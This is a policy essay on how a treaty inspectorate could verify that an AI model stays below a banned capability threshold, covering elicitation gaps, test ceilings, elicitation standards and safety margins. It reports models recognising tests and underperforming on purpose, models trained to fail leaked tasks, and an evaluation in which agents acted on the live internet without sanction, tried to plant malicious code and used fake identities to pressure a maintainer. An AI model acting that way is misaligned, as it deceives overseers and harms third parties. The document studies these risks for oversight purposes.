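One of the clearest changes came on a set of questions about creating biological threats, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer and the retrained model exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing, so an inspectorate that tested only the released version would have found no ability in a model that already had much of it. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

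In hacking, the extra training made almost no difference. Scores on professional-level competition problems rose slightly, within the margin of error, and none of the other methods the team tried added more than four points. The training could not help by removing refusals, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most of the failures the team saw came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as giving up too soon, rather than from a lack of hacking skill. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as a general agent, so the team was not surprised that practice on hacking problems added little. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even this retraining did not bring the model to what the company classes as "High" capability in either field.

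Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more training data or better scaffolds might have drawn out more capability. Their results suggest that further training adds most when a developer has suppressed an ability or left the model's training unfinished. State A could have done either to M, and the inspectorate might not know.

### Methods that appear after release

There is less evidence about methods developed after a model was tested, because testers tend to move on to the next model. Step-by-step prompting, which became widely known in 2022, improved existing large models without changing their weights. Davidson and colleagues estimate that on many benchmarks it helped as much as increasing training compute more than ninefold.

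A more recent case involves the budgets used in hacking tests. Until November 2025, a larger budget had rarely changed the results, so testers had little reason to use one. AISI and Irregular then gave older models much larger budgets and software for summarising earlier work. Those models improved substantially, though less than newer ones. A tester who reported a null result on one of the older models in mid-2025 might have followed the best practice of the time and still missed the capability.

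### When a model exhausts the test

Better elicitation can raise a score only if the test contains tasks the model has not yet solved. METR estimates time horizons by fitting a curve to a model's success rate on more than 100 tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In May 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

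To find the crossing point, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The 55-hour figure reflects this uncertainty in METR's data and doesn't account for better elicitation or for longer tasks that nobody has written, so it is not an upper limit on what Mythos Preview can do. The lower figure of 8.5 hours is more useful because it is based on tasks that the model completed.

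AISI has had the same problem. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's limited hacking suite, with only 2.5 million tokens per task. Harder tests take a long time to build. In a reply in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, METR estimates that an incomplete set of human completion times for two of its task collections took several researcher-years of work, and it expects the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length.

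The test's ceiling would not matter under State A's treaty, because a model that reached it would have exceeded the 10% limit many times over. But if the treaty banned models with a time horizon above, say, 40 hours, METR's tasks could not show whether Mythos Preview was lawful.

### What developers' reports leave out

Most of these measurements come from teams that set out to study elicitation. Stein-Perlman (2025) argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic elicit too weakly in the tests they report with their models, and publish too little for outsiders to check. Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies usually fail to explain why their results, which often seem strong, indicate that a model is safe.

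Independent work supports the charge about disclosure. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but all three did a poor job of listing the elicitation conditions. The comparison doesn't show whether the elicitation itself was weak. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss, published two months after Stein-Perlman's criticism, was a serious attempt at strong elicitation, though only for one model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, found that capability claims in academic papers typically come with no account of the elicitation used, so they describe a testing configuration rather than what the model can do.

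Outside evaluators may also have to rely on what a developer tells them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR confidence in its measurements of GPT-5. METR states that its later assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on the company's assertions about elicitation as well as on test scores and the model's written reasoning. If an inspectorate asked State A for similar assurances, State A would have a strong interest in a null result. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly recognise tests. This could widen the gap between measured and actual capability in ways that comparisons of budgets and scaffolds do not measure.

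### Scores that overstate the danger

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most real work is messier. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. Ability in one field may be a poor guide to ability in another. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives time horizons for visual computer use that are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

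Some ways of getting a higher score would not help in real life. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's submissions was right, and in half of the main runs they told the model whether each submission was correct. The larger budget raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 15.5 points with this feedback and by 8.3 without it. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, but someone relying on a model's scientific advice may have no quick way to check it. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the professional hacking problems. That many tries might be practical on the attacker's own machines but would probably deter anyone trying to go unnoticed on a live network.

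Letting this exaggeration offset the elicitation gap would be a mistake. If the treaty's proxy tasks exaggerate the danger, the drafters should choose different tasks or raise the 10% figure. If inspectors quietly made the allowance themselves, they could clear a model that the treaty bans.

### How large a gap to assume

The gap to plan for between a weaker test and a stronger one depends on the kind of task. On long tasks where a model can check its own work, such as hacking, the evidence supports a gap of about 25 points in success rate, or a factor of seven in task length, when the weaker test uses a small budget. Poor scaffolding has lowered scores by up to about 30 points on software and research questions. On expert maths and knowledge questions, a bigger budget raises scores by about 12 points on average. The gap can be close to zero if the weaker test already had a large budget and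 a good scaffold. If the developer has trained a model to refuse, a test of the released version may miss the ability entirely. Evidence on biology, where a treaty might need it most, is sparse, and none of these figures is a maximum.

A gain in percentage points also means something different for M, which scored zero, than for a model in the middle of the scale. A rough adjustment is to assume that better elicitation multiplies the odds of success by a constant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 33% to 62.2% multiplied the odds by 3.3, and AISI's illustration of a rise from 5% to 30% multiplies them by 8.1.

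| M's true rate under the inspectorate's methods | Odds multiplied by 3.3 | Odds multiplied by 8.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| 4.9% | 14.7% | 29.6% |

M's 60 failures are compatible with both starting rates, so on this assumption the inspectorate can't tell whether better elicitation would take M over the 10% threshold. The assumption also fails if M scored zero because of a missing tool or a refusal, since fixing either one could raise its score from zero to a high level in one step.

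These estimates go out of date within months. In AISI's main experiment, each new generation of models from Anthropic and OpenAI came three to six months after the last. In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons on its hacking tasks were doubling every eight months. It later cut that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then outperformed the new trend. For models released over about a year, the trend was also some 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a long run. Newer models also tend to gain less from splitting a budget between separate attempts, so an old estimate may be too low for long runs and too high for separate attempts. An inspectorate should measure the gap again with each generation of models and not rely on a figure more than about six months old.

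## Fixing in advance how hard testers must try

M has failed all 60 of its tasks, but nobody knows how much better it would do with other testers. State A can argue that the inspectorate made a serious effort and found nothing, while a rival can argue that a better team with a bigger budget would have succeeded. Once the result is in, each side will define "enough effort" to suit itself, so the parties have to agree on a definition before anyone tests a model. An elicitation standard records that definition by setting out what the inspectorate must try before it reports a null result, though meeting the standard can't prove that M lacks the capability.

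### How the OPCW qualifies its laboratories

Chemical weapons inspectors have a similar problem, because a state that receives a damaging laboratory report can always call the laboratory incompetent. The OPCW therefore tests laboratories' proficiency under rules they know beforehand. One laboratory adds chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention to a set of samples, and the laboratories taking the test have 15 days to identify them. They must confirm each identification with two techniques, as is standard, and report it in enough detail for others to check.

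A laboratory that finds and documents every chemical gets an A, and missing any lowers the grade. A laboratory that reports a relevant chemical that isn't there fails the test. To qualify for real samples, a laboratory needs at least two As and a B in its last three tests. If its record falls below that, the OPCW suspends it and sends it no real samples until its results recover.

The OPCW's tests grade laboratories mainly on whether they find what somebody else has hidden. An AI inspectorate could qualify its testing teams in the same way, using models whose capabilities only the organisers know. Some of those models should lack the dangerous capability being tested for, so that a team that reports danger in every model also fails. The inspectorate could infer less from a pass than the OPCW can, though, because a team's skill with one model may not carry over to the next.

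### Existing guidance on elicitation

Published guidance on AI testing already covers much of what a standard would need, but it differs on how hard testers should try. METR (2024) published example guidelines meant to produce a score that reflects what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work, without requiring testers to do all of that work. METR described the guidelines as reasoned guesses and had not yet used them for a full evaluation.

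The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, requires at least "state-of-the-art" elicitation. Testers must be as skilled at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model, and must give the model the tools it will have in normal use. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, likewise bases the level of effort on what realistic adversaries could achieve with their resources.

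If the adversary is a state, testers can match it only by matching the engineers who built M. A standard copied from guidance on criminals and amateurs would require too little of them, and it might also seek the wrong kind of limit. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* distinguishes elicitation that limits what a human adversary could do with a model from elicitation that limits what ordinary inputs might unlock in it. A treaty concerned with models acting on their own must explicitly require the second kind of limit as well.

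AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* focuses on good experimental practice. Its checklist includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping test data out of the development work and reporting both failed and successful methods. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from a network of government AI institutes, leaves red-team testing and expert capability assessment out of its scope. It refers readers to other guidance, including METR's, for the particular difficulties of testing agents. Treaty inspectors would need the most detail in these areas.

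Companies' own safety frameworks would be a poor source of treaty language. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 of these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. For risk treatment, which includes monitoring models against thresholds set in advance, the median was 21%.

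Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether they have kept their word. A treaty that promised "appropriate" elicitation would have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies had reported about their practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their elicitation methods, but the comparison lists nothing for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

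### A draft standard for M

Suppose the parties had agreed on the following rules before State A declared M. The figures are illustrative.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Model version and access | The strongest version State A has, and a version that does not refuse; testers can read its reasoning |
| Tools | Command line, code interpreter, filtered web access and automatic note-keeping; the better of two scaffolds |
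| Attempts and compute | 60 tasks, one attempt at each, 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Further training | Up to 1% of M's training compute |
| Expertise and time | A team that has passed blind trials; 20 working days |
| Sealed tasks | 60 tasks drawn by lot from a pool of 600 |
| Positive control | The procedure has found the capability in at least 21 of 22 controls |
| Stopping rule | Testers fix every simple fault and work on all major causes of failure, or reach day 20 |
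| Scoring rule | Testers correct and rerun any attempt that fails because of a fault or a refusal |
| Expiry | Six months after the test |

State A could offer the inspectorate its public version of M or the strongest version it holds. METR's guidelines favour the highest-performing version. The Commission's code gives testers the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model trained to comply with every request. It also gives them the model's written reasoning and internal signals where appropriate. The Frontier Model Forum recommends low-refusal versions because even people with few resources can often get around refusals. Deeper access makes a null result more convincing but exposes more of State A's secrets. If the standard doesn't name a version, State A can hand over one that refuses dangerous requests, and all 60 failures may reflect refusal rather than inability.

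Companies also have to be required to give testers access. AISI has no regulation to enforce, so it depends on companies' cooperation. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

METR's minimum for tools is step-by-step reasoning, a command line that returns its output to the model, and some way of managing tasks too long for the model's working memory. The parties must also choose between one scaffold for every model, which makes scores comparable, and the best scaffold for each, which a capability limit calls for. State A knows which scaffold suits M but has a reason to supply a poor one, so the draft lets the inspectorate bring its own and use whichever does better on practice tasks. Without a rule on tools, State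 A could leave out a necessary program and still present the result as a full test.

The compute allowance needs a figure for each attempt as well as a total. Sixty attempts at 50 million tokens come to 3 billion tokens. State A might propose spending the same total on 600 tasks at 5 million tokens each. If M failed them all, the upper bound on its success rate would fall from 4.9% to 0.5%, but only because each attempt had become too short for a long task. Developers vary in how many attempts they use. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists 12 for some of OpenAI's hacking tests and between 10 and 50 for Google DeepMind's. Cost is a weak argument for a small budget, because M's whole test would cost about $600 in compute at the $10 or so that AISI paid for an average run with a 50-million-token limit.

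The parties could forbid further training, allow just enough to remove refusals, or let testers train M on tasks like the banned ones. METR recommends at least basic training in following instructions, using tools and working as an agent. The more training the testers do, the easier it is for State A to say that they taught M the capability instead of finding it. Testers can check this by giving the same training to a much weaker model. If that model acquires the capability too, M probably learned it from the training. Without a limit on training, a rival could demand months of it, or State A could refuse to allow even a day. The draft's limit of 1% of training compute follows the survey by Davidson and colleagues, in which most techniques required less extra training than that.

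**The testers and the tasks.** Unless the treaty sets requirements for testers' expertise and time, State A could admit a junior team for a weekend. The Commission's code describes qualified testers by their credentials, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field, and suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Credentials are easy to check but don't show that someone can elicit a capability, so the draft relies on blind trials like the OPCW's. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to work closely with the people who trained the model, but under a treaty those people work for the state that wants a null result. The standard could still oblige them to answer technical questions in writing, which would make a misleading answer easier to prove later.

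METR has testers improve their methods on practice tasks and use a separate test set only for the final score, so they can work hard on M without fitting their methods to the test set. If M does much better on the practice tasks, the methods may have become too specialised, and METR suggests trying a less specialised version. Sealed tasks also make it harder for State A to prepare M for the test. A large pool costs more to write, but it lets the inspectorate retire tasks after use without running out. Results on public tasks would prove little, because M might succeed by having memorised the answers or fail because State A had trained it to.

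For the positive control, METR advises running the whole procedure on a reference model to see whether the score is reasonable, and perhaps also on a password-locked model. A treaty needs a minimum detection rate, because otherwise the inspectorate could run a control, miss the capability and clear M anyway. The draft requires 95% confidence that *q1*, the chance that the procedure finds a capability the model has, is at least 0.8. Finding the capability in 14 of 14 controls, or in 21 of 22, would meet this requirement. If the prior probability that M is capable were 30%, a null result from a procedure with a *q1* of 0.8 would reduce it to 7.9%.

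Testing the controls would take longer than testing M. At 20 working days each, 22 controls would occupy one team for 440 days, or almost two years of work. The inspectorate therefore has to divide them among several teams before any state declares a model. The resulting rate is an average across teams, so a weak team could go unnoticed. Giving each team a fresh control alongside M, without saying which is which, would provide some check on this.

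The parties could fix the hours of work or let the testers continue until they stop making progress. METR's rule depends on why the model fails. Spurious failures have an easy general remedy, as when the model refuses or a bug cuts off its instructions. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious remedy. METR also describes tradeoffs, in which a change that helps on one task may hurt on others. For example, a model that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens.

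Without a stopping rule, State A and its rival would never agree on when the testers had done enough. Under METR's rule, testers work through the practice tasks until they have fixed every spurious failure and addressed all the major types of failure. They may also stop after addressing the five most important causes if new types keep appearing. That exception saves money, but new types of failure suggest that more work might help, so the draft drops it and lets testers stop early only if they reach the deadline. They should report whether they finished or ran out of time. They should also extend the token budget if M is still getting further through its tasks when it reaches the limit. Since M scored zero, its success rate can't show this, so they would have to track how many steps of each task it completed.

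The same transcripts can give different scores depending on how testers count runs spoiled by a fault. Suppose a broken tool caused six of M's 60 failures. If the testers leave them in the count, the upper bound on M's success rate is 4.9%. If they discard them, it is 5.4%. If they count them as successes, which METR permits for spurious failures, M has six successes and cannot pass a test that allows one. When time permits, the fairest choice is to fix the fault and rerun the tasks. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that testers will overestimate a model if they treat real failures as spurious. METR's guidelines therefore ask them to explain every failed run in writing so that a third party can check the explanations against the transcripts. State A needs protection too. If State A says M had memorised the answer to a task it solved, the scoring rule should require specific evidence, such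 as long passages that match a published solution.

The treaty also has to set an expiry date for results, or State A could rely for years on a test that no competent team would still accept. The Frontier Model Forum suggests either leaving room for better techniques or treating results as valid for a limited time. A shorter period requires more frequent testing, but a longer one makes it more likely that better methods will make the result out of date. The draft sets six months because estimates of the elicitation gap go out of date quickly. Even that may be too long if the developer keeps training its model, as Mythos Preview's later success on Cooling Tower showed. Clearance should therefore lapse at once if State A changes M's weights.

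### Who runs the tests

Inspectors could watch State A's engineers test M or test it themselves. The engineers know M best, but they want it to fail the tests, and an observer may not notice when they put little effort into a prompt. Inspectors who run the tests don't have that conflict of interest, but they need far more access.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how one state could evaluate another's model. Inspectors have to be sure that they have the right model, both sides have to protect sensitive information, and the tests have to work. Scher and Thiergart suggest protecting the information with trusted execution environments, which are secure areas of a chip that could run only code both sides had approved, without giving either side the other's data. The same technology could help inspectors confirm that the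 weights they test match those the other state uses in practice. Simple versions may be available soon, but existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often replace the technology where it falls short. For M, that might mean inspectors working inside State A's data centre. They also suggest that an AI system both sides trust could evaluate M and reveal only the result. This would let M be examined more closely without exposing its secrets, but it requires advances in AI that may not come, and the parties would first have to agree that the system was trustworthy.

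Scher and Thiergart warn that even if chips solved the problems of secrecy and authenticity, many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify effectively because the science of evaluation is at such an early stage. Inspectors could confirm that State A had provided every tool and token the standard required and still be unable to prove that the elicitation was sufficient. They may never be able to prove this for more advanced models, particularly ones that recognise tests and perform badly on purpose.

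### Keeping the standard current

A standard that looks demanding when states sign a treaty may look lax a year later. The chairs who led the drafting of the Commission's code recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year cycle would be too slow for the figures in M's draft, because Anthropic and OpenAI have been releasing new generations of models every three to six months.

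The treaty itself could list the ten items, with the figures in an annex that a technical committee revises every six months. The committee could add a new elicitation method if the method found the capability in controls where the existing procedure had missed it. This would give the parties an experiment to run when they disagree. Revisions should apply only to later tests, so that nobody can change the rules while M is being tested.

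State A might still block every revision, so the annex could include a default, such as doubling the token budget at each date when the committee fails to agree. After two years of deadlock, the budget would be 800 million tokens per attempt. At AISI's earlier cost per run, 60 attempts would cost about $9,600, which a treaty body could afford. The default would reduce the damage from a deadlock but not remove it, because more tokens won't make up for a missing technique.

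### Training a model to the test

State A has an incentive to make its model score low, whereas test designers usually worry that a developer will inflate its model's score by training it on the answers. METR notes that a developer could adjust a model to fail an evaluation's specific tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, and says that active elicitation makes this harder.

The size of the task pool matters because a leak of a given size exposes a smaller share of a larger pool. Suppose M's true success rate is 20%, twice the banned threshold, and State A has trained it to fail every leaked task. If half of the pool has leaked, M's measured rate falls to 10%, and it has only a 1.4% chance of passing a 60-task test that allows one success. If nine tenths have leaked, the measured rate is 2% and the chance of passing is 66%. The test can therefore still work after a partial leak,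 provided that M does not learn to fail similar tasks it has never seen. M might learn to do this, and a larger pool would not help with that.

State A could also exploit the published rules, for example by using the token limit to train M to give up early or to choose methods that take too long. METR lists both as spurious failures that testers should correct. The inspectorate could check whether testers notice such tricks by having a separate team read the standard and build some of the positive controls to defeat it.

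### The danger of strong elicitation

Under an elicitation standard, testers try to make a model as dangerous as they can, and their methods may be dangerous if others obtain them. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* points out that publishing evaluation methods lets outsiders check and improve them, but that the evaluations may contain hazardous information. For M, the inspectorate could publish its budgets, qualifications and detection rates while keeping its prompts, training data and tasks secret. A few experts from each party could examine the secret material on site. Outside evaluators' access to models also needs protection. A 2026 report from RUSI, a British security think tank, found that the security risks of such access are poorly mapped and inadequately standardised, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

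A test can also do harm directly. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking evaluation in July 2026 in which AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure their full abilities. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

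In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI discovered the activity when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic, and stopped the runs within about an hour. It found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow.

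The incident also bears on how inspectors count results. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its intended scope. If a treaty test included tasks that really were impossible, it would record failures unrelated to the model's ability. If ten of M's 60 tasks were unsolvable, the bound on its success rate would rise from 4.9% to 5.8%. One agent also left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so those runs were not independent. Inspectors should check that every task has a solution and that no run can leave anything behind for later runs.

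AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) says that AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. AISI then resumed most of its evaluation work. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends limiting agents' permissions, giving them short-lived credentials and rehearsing emergency shutdowns. It also warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

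Such restrictions may weaken elicitation, since a real attacker would have the open internet. The inspectorate can measure the loss by running its positive controls under the same restrictions. If it still finds the capability in 21 of the 22 controls, the closed environment meets the standard. If the rate drops, it can copy useful websites and software into the environment and rerun the controls before testing M.

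The treaty must also specify what happens to M if the inspectorate has to stop testing, as AISI did. If M stays restricted, State A is penalized for an accident it may not have caused. If State A may use M in the meantime, a state with a dangerous model would benefit from an accident during testing. A reasonable compromise would be to keep M restricted for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, and then require the inspectorate to move the test to another qualified team.

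## Setting the limit below the banned threshold

Even a team that meets the elicitation standard may clear a model that better testers could push past 10%. A treaty can allow for this by setting its trigger level below the banned threshold. State A loses the use of any model that falls between the two, so it will want to know why the margin is that wide.

### The margin for M

M's score could understate its capability because the testers had an unlucky sample, because their methods were weaker than the best available, or because better methods will appear before the next test. Drafters can express the effects of weaker methods and later progress as two multipliers. Let *E* be the factor by which the best existing elicitation would raise M's measured success rate, and *G* the factor by which new methods would raise it further while the clearance lasts. Then:

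- trigger level = banned threshold / (*E* × *G*)

To allow for sampling error, the inspectorate compares the trigger level with the upper bound on M's success rate at 95% confidence rather than with the raw score.

If better elicitation could triple the rate, and we leave later progress aside for now, the trigger level is a third of 10%, or about 3.3%. M's 60 straight failures give an upper bound of 4.9%, which is no longer low enough, but 89 straight failures would put the bound below the trigger level. The inspectorate could draw another 29 sealed tasks and run them for about $290 in compute.

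To tolerate one success, the inspectorate needs 141 attempts. It has to choose between the two designs before testing starts. If it planned 89 attempts and went on to 141 only after seeing a single success, a model exactly at the trigger level would pass about 7.5% of the time, instead of the 5% the parties agreed to.

Under the draft standard, a result remains valid for six months. If new methods raised M's success rate by half in that time, *G* would be 1.5 and the trigger level would fall to 2.2%.

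| *E* × *G* | Trigger level | Straight failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 3 | 3.3% | 89 |
| 4.5 | 2.2% | 134 |
| 10 | 1% | 299 |

The factor of three is an assumption, and nobody has measured the factor for M. Three is close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 3.3-fold gain in the odds of success, but with the 8.1-fold gain in AISI's hacking illustration, M would need 220 straight failures. Whether drafters multiply the rate or the odds matters much less. Tripling the odds instead of the rate would put the trigger level at 3.6% and require 83 failures.

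A fixed safety factor does not protect against a sudden jump from a test score of zero, which can happen when somebody supplies a missing tool or undoes a trained refusal. The margin is therefore useful only after testers have dealt with these problems.

### The hundredfold factor in toxicology

Toxicologists have a similar problem when they set a safe daily intake for a pesticide or food additive. They give groups of animals different doses and look for the highest dose that causes no observed harm. That is a null result from a small sample of animals rather than people. If ten rats stay healthy at some dose, the true rate of harm among rats could still be as high as 26%, by the same formula that applies to ten failed attempts by a model.

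In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration argued for setting the limit for people by dividing the dose that is harmless to animals by 100. Regulators usually explain the figure as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people, multiplied by 10 for differences among people. If animals tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5.

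The World Health Organization's 1994 guidance on deriving exposure limits split each factor of 10 into two parts, one for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and one for how strongly tissues react to it. A manufacturer with good data on one part can replace the default for that part and keep the rest. An AI treaty could do the same. If the inspectorate ran its procedure on many positive controls, and a much better funded team then raised the controls' success rates by a factor of only 1.5, the parties might accept 1.5 instead of three. The trigger level would rise to 6.7%, and M's 60 failures would again be enough to pass. This would give State A a reason to help improve the tests.

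Multiplying several cautious factors can produce an unreasonably low limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency adds factors for short studies and thin data, and its 2002 review of the method recommended capping the combined factor at 3,000. Uncertainty greater than that is a reason to get better data. Likewise, a combined factor of 100 would lower the trigger level for M to 0.1% and require M to fail 2,995 times in a row. At that point, the drafters should probably improve the elicitation instead of widening the margin.

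The factor of 100 began as a judgement, although later comparisons across many chemicals have given its parts some support. Elicitation factors have had no comparable check. Even in toxicology, a tenfold allowance for differences between species would have been too small for thalidomide, which caused severe limb defects in babies at doses far below those that caused no such defects in rats.

### Iraq's missiles

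After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Range is hard to verify because it depends on the payload, the fuel and how long the engine burns, and because a state can fly a missile well short of its full range while inspectors watch.

The UN's first inspection body for Iraq, UNSCOM, therefore added limits on things that inspectors could see. In 1994 its chairman told Iraq by letter to keep its missiles' diameter below 600 millimetres, and a 1997 letter prohibited Iraq from using engines from certain surface-to-air missiles in ballistic ones. A wider missile has room for more fuel, so the diameter limit, which inspectors could check with a tape measure, left some distance between what Iraq could build and what the resolution banned.

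Iraq later developed the Al Samoud 2, which was 760 millimetres across. On 27 January 2003, Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that Iraq had ignored the letter about diameter and that the missile had flown as far as 183 kilometres in tests. Iraq had reported these flights itself, but said that the test missiles lacked guidance equipment and that the finished weapon would be heavier and stay within the limit. Blix thought the missile might well be banned but wanted further technical work before deciding.

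In February UNMOVIC put the question to a panel of experts from several countries. They concluded unanimously, from data Iraq had supplied, that both declared versions could fly more than 150 kilometres. Blix ordered Iraq to destroy them. Iraq began on 1 March and had destroyed about 70 when the inspectors left shortly before the invasion.

If M passed 10% with a tool that State A never gives its own users, State A could argue, much as Iraq did, that its finished product was lawful. The UN panel assessed what the missile could do, and the same test would apply to M under an AI treaty that defines capability by the best available elicitation.

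The diameter limit worked as a warning, since anyone who measured the missile could see a breach. But it did not settle the dispute. UNSCOM had set it by letter, and Blix based his final ruling on the range limit, which was in the resolution and the UN's monitoring plan and took an expert panel to apply. If negotiators want crossing a treaty's trigger level to have consequences of its own, the signed text should state both the level and the consequences.

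### Margins in existing AI rules

The European Commission's code requires a safety margin when a company decides whether the risk from its model is acceptable. The company must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, weak elicitation, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past and safeguards that might fail. The first two correspond to *G* and *E*. The code gives no figure for either and requires only that the margin be appropriate to the risk. If the code applied to a 10% threshold, one company could assume a combined factor of 1.2 and start restrictions at 8.3%, another could assume a factor of 5 and start at 2%, and both could argue that they had complied.

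Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Commission has had powers since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. But companies still partly define the standards it judges them by, including when to stop testing. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* likewise finds that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that their different methods and baselines make the results hard to compare. A regulator can negotiate with a handful of companies over such differences, but rival states would each suspect the other of choosing the narrower margin, so a treaty needs to state the margin as a number.

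Some companies once published numerical testing intervals. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and at least every three months. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training, with early-warning tests that would leave a buffer in between. Its February 2025 revision replaced the sixfold figure with an "alert threshold", a score meant to show that a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. This threshold is effectively a trigger level, but outsiders can't calculate it.

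In November 2026 Anthropic went further and acted on a forecast. One threshold in its safety policy concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November, in which Anthropic stated that it had determined it met this threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. In a document dated the day before, the company wrote that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

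Declaring a threshold met before any tested model reaches it has the same effect as a generous *G*. This can work inside a company that trusts its own forecasts, but it would be difficult between states, because a rival could declare on a forecast alone that M's successor was bound to be dangerous, and State A would have no measurement to rebut this.

### Limits on training compute

Several treaty drafts set the margin on training compute rather than test scores. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft agreement to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit the code and data in advance and get written approval from American and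 Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no permission.

A separate rule bans giving an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty can't stop people from using those models but think it can prevent large modifications.

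They would have preferred to limit capability itself, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and compute is relatively easy to define and measure. The ban starts slightly below the compute used for strong models in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They did not expect models below that threshold to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a buffer against better algorithms. They call their numbers best guesses.

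The lower limit of 10^22 operations is high enough that a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed it by accident. The draft would leave clusters of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips unmonitored. A 16-chip cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations. The same cluster would take about two years to reach 10^24.

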